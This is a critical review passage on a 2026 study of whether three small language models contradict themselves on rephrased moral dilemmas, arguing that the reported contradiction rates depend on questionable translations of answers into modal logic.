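In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B contradict themselves when a moral question is rephrased. The four scenarios concern library funding, hospital funding, a remorseful employee who faces dismissal, and lying to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her late husband. For each scenario, they wrote three questions each in the language of duty, consequences and virtue, which gave 36 prompts and, across the three models, 108 responses. Gemini and human annotators translated the responses into modal formulas. The researchers compared the formulas in pairs, always within the same model, scenario and moral theory.

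| Moral theory | Contradictory pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 of 36 | 25% |
| Utilitarianism | 7 of 36 | 19% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 of 36 | 8% |

Nokhiz and colleagues emphasise a contradiction rate of up to 78%. That figure comes from a single combination, the dementia scenario under deontology, where the rate was seven in nine pairs. Across all pairs, it was 19 in 108, or 18%. The team argues that a model must be able to reproduce its own moral commitments before it makes sense to ask whether those commitments match human values.

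Even the lower figure depends on the translation. In one question about the dying mother, "Is this morally correct?" refers to lying to her, and in another it refers to telling her the truth. Llama answered the first by saying that the moral correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. It answered the second by saying that correctness depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her from harm. The formulas use one symbol, M, for moral correctness in both answers, and they translate "depends on" as "if and only if":

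- M ↔ B, where B is "motivations and consequences form the basis of the decision".
- M ↔ O(W ∧ E), where W is "honesty is weighed against protecting her from harm" and E is "long-term consequences are considered".

Nokhiz and colleagues infer that B is equivalent to O(W ∧ E), observe that the two differ in meaning, and record an inconsistency. But "whether it is right depends on your motives" doesn't mean that it is right exactly when motives play a part. The two formulas also don't contradict each other, since both are true whenever M, B and O(W ∧ E) are all true.

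In the library scenario, one of Llama's answers described giving resources to smaller branches as "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", and the translation into formulas turned this into an obligation. Another answer said that favouring the busy branches might also be justifiable, which counted as a contradiction. If "justifiable" means "permitted", the two answers are compatible. Llama may well have been inconsistent in some of these cases, and its evasive answers would be of little use to anyone seeking advice. But a contradiction between the formulas is evidence that the model is inconsistent only if the formulas accurately represent its answers.

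These results also describe older models. The five that Ozeki and colleagues tested date from 2024, as do the two in Farjami and colleagues' study, and Nokhiz and colleagues used three small models, the newest from August 2025. Dou and colleagues tested newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Qwen3.5 models), but on applying statutes, not on the inference patterns or the rephrased dilemmas, and they ran both GPT models with the reasoning effort set to "none". None of the four studies includes a flagship model from the summer of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The problems with "can choose to" and "depends on" come from how researchers formalised the sentences, so a stronger model would still be scored against the same answer key.
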